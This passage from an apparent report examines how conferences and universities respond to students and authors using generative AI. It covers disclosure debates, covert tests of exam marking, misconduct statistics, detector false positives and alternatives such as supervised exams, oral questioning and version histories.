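The co-chair argues instead for judging a paper by whether its claims are correct, its references are real and others can reproduce its results. In the co-chair's view, readers learn almost nothing from a statement that the authors used ChatGPT to improve the writing, and restrictions encourage concealment. *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (Hosseini et al., 2025) also opposes compulsory disclosure of writing help.

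Limits on editing and translation also affect people who write in a second language the most. Gray considers translation one of the best uses of language models because it lets more researchers take part in science that is mostly published in English. In ICML's early surveys, about 40% of respondents said that a ban on writing help would hamper them and might lead them to stop reviewing. Such a ban hampers honest people, while those who ignore it still get the help. Some ICML reviewers therefore wanted conferences to allow broad use and focus on the quality of reviews.

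Gray accepts the argument about language but still wants more disclosure. Readers who notice signs of a model and find no explanation may suspect misconduct. An author who used the model only to translate can say so in a short statement.

Judging papers only on quality has a serious weakness, because it takes reviewers' time, which conferences are short of. The co-chair concedes that polished bad papers waste more of that time than obviously bad ones, and hopes AI tools will help reviewers cope. If such tools could reliably find serious errors at little cost, the case for limiting how authors write would be much weaker.

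Organisers can also reduce the load by limiting how many papers each person submits, one of the measures that Kim and colleagues suggest. They can enforce a limit without knowing how anyone wrote their papers, and authors can still get help with their English. But a limit would turn away good papers from productive groups, and people determined to flood a conference could spread their submissions across more names.

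## Responses of universities and instructors

A university has to give every student a mark, and a student found to have committed misconduct can lose the degree, whereas a conference can reject a doubtful paper and leave its authors free to submit it elsewhere. In most courses, the first safeguard is the person who marks the work.

### What markers notice

In the summer of 2023, researchers secretly tested the exam system at the University of Reading. They submitted 63 sets of answers written by GPT-4 to at-home exams in five psychology modules, using accounts for 33 invented students. The generated work made up about 5% of all submissions (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024, *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*).

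Some of the exams asked for four short answers and others for a 1,500-word essay. The researchers gave GPT-4 the exam questions with a standard prompt and submitted its answers almost unedited. The markers didn't know about the experiment and had no AI detector. Their department had told them to look out for answers that seemed too good to be true, covered material outside the module or cited references that didn't support the claims.

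The markers flagged four of the 63 submissions (6%) for any kind of poor practice, and mentioned AI in only two cases. All four were sets of short answers, and the markers flagged none of the 17 essays. On average, the generated work scored just over five percentage points higher than the students' work, or about half a degree class. The final-year module, which had just three generated essays, was the only one where it scored towards the bottom of the class.

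Scarfe and colleagues think that 6% overstates how much cheating markers catch, because a real student would probably edit the answers. But the marking was anonymous, so nobody could compare a submission with the student's earlier work, as a thesis supervisor can. The test also doesn't measure how well markers can tell AI-written work from honest work. If they flag 6% of honest submissions too, a flag is not evidence of cheating.

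The test covered timed exams when chatbots were new, so the 94% that went undetected is not an estimate for computing reports in 2026. In *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025), the nearest later test, graders unknowingly marked two generated submissions in each of two take-home exams, alongside 134 student submissions in one and 122 in the other. The researchers had found the generated solutions easy to recognise and adjusted them before grading, so the study measured the marks the solutions received, not how often graders detected them. *Evaluation in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises a study by Deans and colleagues of graduate coursework, in which even subject experts were only slightly better than chance at recognising ChatGPT's work.

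A large computing course may have no human reader who could become suspicious of a student's work. *Cheating with AI*, by Rytilahti, Puhtila and Kaila, describes an introductory course at the University of Turku that 500 to 600 students take each year and in which software marks all the weekly exercises.

### From cheating to a recorded case

A marker's suspicion enters the statistics only if the university investigates and upholds it. For *Revealed*, The Guardian asked 155 UK universities for their proven cases, and 131 supplied some data, though not for every year or type of misconduct. NDTV's *Nearly 7,000 UK University Students Caught Cheating Using AI* (2025) reports that the survey found 5.1 confirmed cases per 1,000 students in 2023–24, up from 1.6 a year earlier. More recent figures cover only undergraduates in the Russell Group, an association of 24 research universities. The news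 site DESIblitz reports that these universities penalised more than 2,000 undergraduates for misusing AI in 2024–25, compared with about 700 the year before.

The number of recorded cases is a product:

recorded cases = students who cheat × share whom staff report × share of reports that the university upholds

Suppose that a university has 10,000 students and that 1,200 of them cheat with a model every year. In the second year, markers become more alert, and the misconduct panel becomes more willing to act:

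| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Students who cheat | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Share whom staff report | 5% | 8% |
| Students reported | 60 | 96 |
| Share of reports upheld | 50% | 62.5% |
| Recorded cases | 30 | 60 |

Recorded cases double although cheating has not changed. They could also fall while cheating rose, for example if the university stopped using its detector or started requiring stronger evidence. The formula leaves out honest students whom a panel wrongly finds guilty, who would add to the total.

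Universities differ greatly at these steps. Scottish Legal News' *AI cheating cases on the rise among Scots law students* reports that AI's share of cheating investigations at one law school rose from 43% in 2023–24 to 69% the next year. Strathclyde had investigated one law student for cheating of any kind in five years. It's hard to believe the students differed that much. Times Higher Education's *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities* (2024) found that suspected cases had risen up to fifteenfold at some Russell Group universities, and it also found "patchy record-keeping" and inconsistent detection.

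In the Guardian's figures, confirmed cases of ordinary plagiarism fell from 19 to 15.2 per 1,000 students by 2023–24, about as much as AI cases rose. Students may have switched from copying text to generating it with AI, or staff with limited time may have pursued AI cases instead of plagiarism cases.

The records miss most cheating. Newton's survey of British undergraduates, which covers nearly the same 12 months, estimated that 8.87% had cheated with AI based on direct questions and 21.9% based on list questions. If each of the 5.1 recorded cases per 1,000 students involved a different student, universities caught between one in 17 and one in 43 of those who cheated. The comparison is rough because the survey excluded first-years and the records include them.

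### Where computing students and instructors draw the line

Lin and colleagues compared what 16 computer science students did with what six instructors accepted, using the students' own chat logs for five kinds of task:

| Task | What students did | What instructors thought |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Ten of the 11 who generated text used it in their work, mostly with small edits | Five of six opposed this, but all accepted polishing, translation and help with ideas |
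| Quizzes | Four of five copied answers when a deadline was close | Students should try first, then use a model to check |
| Programming | Six of nine copied code for projects and changed little | Often acceptable in large projects, but not when learning a language |
| Project-based learning | Most used suggestions as a starting point | Acceptable if students still defined the problem themselves |
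| Finding information | All asked for explanations or summaries | Acceptable if students checked for errors |

The sample is far too small to estimate rates, but it shows why a single rule for a whole department would fail. One instructor forbids students to copy generated code in Python and Java courses but encourages it in software engineering, where students are meant to learn the whole development process. Lin and colleagues found that students cared mostly about the finished product and instructors about the thinking behind it. For a lab report, one student gave a model the aims, code, data and results, and handed in what it wrote with minor edits. The experiment was real, but an instructor objected that such reports stop students from learning to analyse data.

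Most of the instructors wanted models to question students about their argument before drafting anything. Seven of the 11 students who generated text did not want a model to withhold full essays, and three said they would switch to another model. A university that supplied such a tool would therefore mainly help students who already wanted to learn.

De Souza Santos and colleagues asked software engineering students about their own improper use of language models. Of the students who had misuse to report, about 71% had misused a model in programming assignments, 41% in design or documentation, 34% in essays or reflections and 15% in major exams. These percentages don't measure how common misuse is among all students.

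Heavy workloads or overlapping deadlines made misuse more tempting for 78% of the students, and remote work did for 60%. Only 34% blamed unclear rules, and the same share believed that nobody would detect it. Students may prefer to blame their workload, but these answers suggest that clearer rules alone would not stop most of the misuse. Harsher penalties would not stop it either, because 45% already expected a zero or a failed course if caught, and many thought they were unlikely to be caught.

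### The options for a large course

The table compares six responses for a computing course of 500 students. The staff hours are illustrative and assume 15 minutes of questions and five minutes of note-taking per student, or ten minutes to read each version history.

| Response | What it can verify | Extra cost | What it stops measuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | That the wording resembles a model's | A licence, and an inquiry into each flag | Nothing, because the task stays the same |
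| Supervised exam | What a student can do alone that day | Rooms, supervisors and perhaps secure computers | Research, revision and long projects |
| Oral questions | That a student can explain the work | About 170 staff hours | Writing, if the talk replaces the report |
| Drafts and version histories | How the text developed | About 80 staff hours, or less if staff check only doubtful cases | Nothing directly |
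| Stated levels of permitted use | Nothing without other evidence | Time to write and explain the rules | Nothing directly |
| Tasks that assume model use | The quality of the result and of the student's instructions | Marking prompts and records as well as reports | Unaided writing |

### Detectors and wrongful accusations

Several universities have dropped detectors, though not always because of errors. *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that Southampton, Newcastle and Westminster will not renew their contracts with Turnitin, whose software also checks for plagiarism. Southampton and Newcastle cited the possible use of students' work to train AI. Turnitin says it trains a classifier to recognise AI writing but does not train a generative model. Only Westminster cited concerns about accuracy, calling AI detectors "probabilistic rather than conclusive"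 and pointing to the risk of false positives. It also found the plagiarism checker largely useless for detecting AI-generated work and preferred a single submission system. University College London is reviewing its use of Turnitin, according to *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

Nine South African universities described their policies to ITWeb. *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (Mashabane, 2026) reports that some had stopped using detectors, one had never started, and many would not treat a score as conclusive. In the United States, *Detectors Out* (Token Runner, 2026) quotes Yale's teaching centre as saying it does not endorse detection software, and reports that Washington State University cancelled its contract in February.

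Washington State estimated in its memo that its detector had wrongly flagged almost 1,500 of nearly 150,000 assignments in one term. The university got this figure by applying an assumed 1% false positive rate to every assignment, not by counting errors. The hearing results are better evidence. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector was the only evidence. Some of those students may have used AI improperly, but the university put them all through hearings without evidence that could show whether they had.

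A hearing can harm a student even if it clears them. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) cites interviews with students accused of paying others to do their work, who described the process as "mess, stress and trauma". It also cites Van Vlasselaer and colleagues (2026), who tested four detectors on 160 documents of known origin. False positives were rare and one tool did well even on disguised text, but the researchers still advised against using a detector as the only evidence in a serious case.

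Universities that give less weight to detectors need other ways to establish misconduct. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) reviewed the misconduct procedures of all 140 UK universities and found that they increasingly rely on declarations, oral exams and admissions of guilt, with fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect.

A student's admission can settle a case. In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026), the researchers ran two free detectors on 36 student texts, and the two scores differed by an average of 26 percentage points. They relied instead on an expert, who judged one text to be mostly or wholly generated, and the student admitted it. But nobody established how the other 35 students had worked, so the case doesn't show how many generated texts the expert missed. An admission is also weaker evidence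 if an accused student expects a lighter penalty for confessing.

### Supervised exams

Supervised exams avoid the question of who wrote a text at home. Interest in them grew after an episode, analysed by Topaz and Bahl, in an economics course at Brown University in spring 2026. The professor, Roberto Serrano, told students to complete a take-home midterm without notes or other help. The 86 students averaged 96 out of 100, although earlier midterms, which Serrano considers easier, had averaged between 65 and 80. Many students gave the same convoluted proof that ChatGPT produced.

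Serrano then announced a supervised final. Twenty-seven students dropped the course or missed the exam. The other 59 had averaged 95.7 on the midterm but only 48.8 on the final. Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had cheated.

The average could have fallen without cheating, because the final may have been harder or supervision may have made students anxious. Topaz and Bahl therefore looked at whether students who did better on the midterm also did better on the final. The correlation was 0.06, whereas explanations that don't involve cheating predict roughly 0.4 to 0.7. In a pre-ChatGPT study of about 2,000 students in 18 courses, marks from unsupervised and supervised work had a correlation of 0.59.

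They also ran permutation tests, which repeatedly shuffle the final marks among the students and compare the real pairs with the shuffled ones. The real pairs did not match better than the shuffled ones. If the link had been as strong as the innocent explanations predict, the tests would have found it more than 90% of the time.

The midterm marks were almost no help in predicting how students would do on the final. Widespread cheating would produce that result, but so would a final that tested largely different knowledge and skills. Topaz and Bahl stress that the marks alone can't identify a single cheat or justify a penalty. A computing teacher who compares strong reports with weak exam scripts faces a more severe version of the same problem, because writing a report and sitting an exam do require different skills.

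Universities can use supervised exams to protect future marks from cheating without accusing anyone over past work. Princeton cut its scheduled take-home finals from 168 in spring 2025 to 49 a year later. But supervised exams are not completely secure. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) covers a New Zealand case involving smart glasses, which an expert called "the tip of the iceberg".

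The main objection to moving all assessment into supervised settings is that it would test only a narrow group of skills, as Chirikov, who led the *Science* study of American students, told Kapoor. Students also need to learn by working on something for a long time and repeatedly revising their writing or code. In a computing exam, students can criticise an unfamiliar experiment, but they can't spend six weeks finding and comparing 30 papers.

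Chirikov and a co-author, René Kizilcec, nevertheless take the threat to marks seriously. In The Star's *'Very serious': Researchers sound alarm over AI misuse at university*, Kizilcec warns that misuse damages the credibility of degrees. The team wants degree programmes to find new ways of measuring knowledge and skills that students can't fake with AI. Chirikov argues that departments, or even individual courses, should design these themselves because misuse and the skills at stake vary by field. This argument fits the case of the instructor with opposite rules for two courses. The proposal is more a general direction than a specific method, and Chirikov concedes that it will be hard to carry out in subjects that build up skills over time.

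### Questions about the submitted work

With oral questioning, instructors can keep long written assignments and check whether students understand what they submitted. Many universities already do this for theses, where an examiner can ask why the student chose a dataset or rejected an obvious alternative. It adds little work for a thesis, but questioning 500 students about each weekly lab report would take about 170 hours a week, at 20 minutes per student, which would be impossible for most teaching teams.

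Staff can save time by questioning only a random sample of students. If they speak to 10% of the class after each assignment, they need about 17 hours. A student who hands in five generated reports then has a 41% chance of being questioned at least once, far higher than the chance of a recorded case. Because selection is random, an invitation also doesn't imply suspicion.

As in Shah's meetings with authors, passing doesn't prove authorship, although a student who studies a generated report at least learns something. Honest students can also fail, and about 100 of 500 would do so at the error rate of the greCAPTCHA trial. Staff should therefore look at drafts before accusing anyone who performs poorly.

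Speaking to students also ends anonymous marking, and it may favour those who are confident or fluent in the language. A course can reduce this advantage by using the conversation only to confirm authorship and giving marks for the written report. In group projects, staff have to question each member separately, because one student may understand work that the others generated with a language model.

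### Drafts and declared levels of use

A version history can show how a text developed, as in the NeurIPS appeals, though a determined student can fake one. Teachers have the advantage that they can require one from the start of the course.

Even a genuine edit history may not be enough to decide whether a student's use of a language model was acceptable, because staff still need a rule for judging what the history shows. Three of Lin and colleagues' students used the outline-to-essay method on which the instructors disagreed. Their histories would show real work on the outline, then a large block of generated text and a few small edits, and the instructors would still disagree about whether to allow it.

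Instructors can set a rule for each assignment by stating the level of model use it permits. A teacher might allow no use in one assignment, help with ideas and editing in the next, and drafting with disclosure in a third. This lets a course protect the skill that each assignment is meant to teach. It also protects honest students, who can check whether a grammar tool's rewriting feature is allowed. But instructors can't see whether students follow the rule at home. A signed declaration mainly makes a later misconduct case clearer, since the student can't easily plead ignorance.

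### Tasks that assume model use

Some instructors prefer to include models in the assignment. Lin and colleagues found one who was willing to accept generated essays if students submit their prompts. This instructor reasons that students who don't understand the topic will write poor prompts and get a poor essay. Another gives a bonus for skilful, documented use and a zero for unacknowledged text that appears generated.

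The first instructor's reasoning was easier to defend when models needed detailed guidance. If a model can write a good essay from the assignment sheet alone, an instructor can learn little about the student from the result, and a second model can write an impressive set of prompts. Enforcing the zero for undocumented use also brings back the problem of recognising generated text. Four of the six instructors supported marking usage records in programming projects, where students have to make many decisions and test the results, but all six considered marking them unsuitable for quizzes.

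Other teachers try to set tasks that models handle badly. Rytilahti and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a 300-word essay on an augmented reality application that their university had developed. The model invented an answer at first, but produced a much better one when told to search the web. A question about local material therefore protects a course only if the material is not online and students do not upload it.

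*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) uses exercises that lead particular models to give telltale answers. If a student's answers match a model's across the assignment, blind copying becomes the more likely explanation. In tests on simulated students, using teachers' estimates of how often honest students would give the same answers, the method caught at least 95% of blind copying and wrongly flagged fewer than 8 in 10,000 honest students. The results depend on those estimates, and the error rate rose to about one in 50 under more cautious assumptions.

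The method also worked badly on some newer models. To catch 95% of copying from GPT-5.4, it would have to flag about 26% of honest students. If 5% of the class had copied, only about one flag in six would be correct. A teacher would have to test and perhaps rewrite the exercises whenever students moved to a new model. Students who reworded or thought about the answers would still go undetected.

Tasks that assume model use avoid this race, but they can also be unfair because students may not have equal access to models. Chirikov and colleagues found that students from low-income families used AI less. Chirikov expects the gap to widen as better models become more expensive, and considers the gap more important than the cheating. A course that gives marks for working with a model would therefore need to provide every student with the same one.
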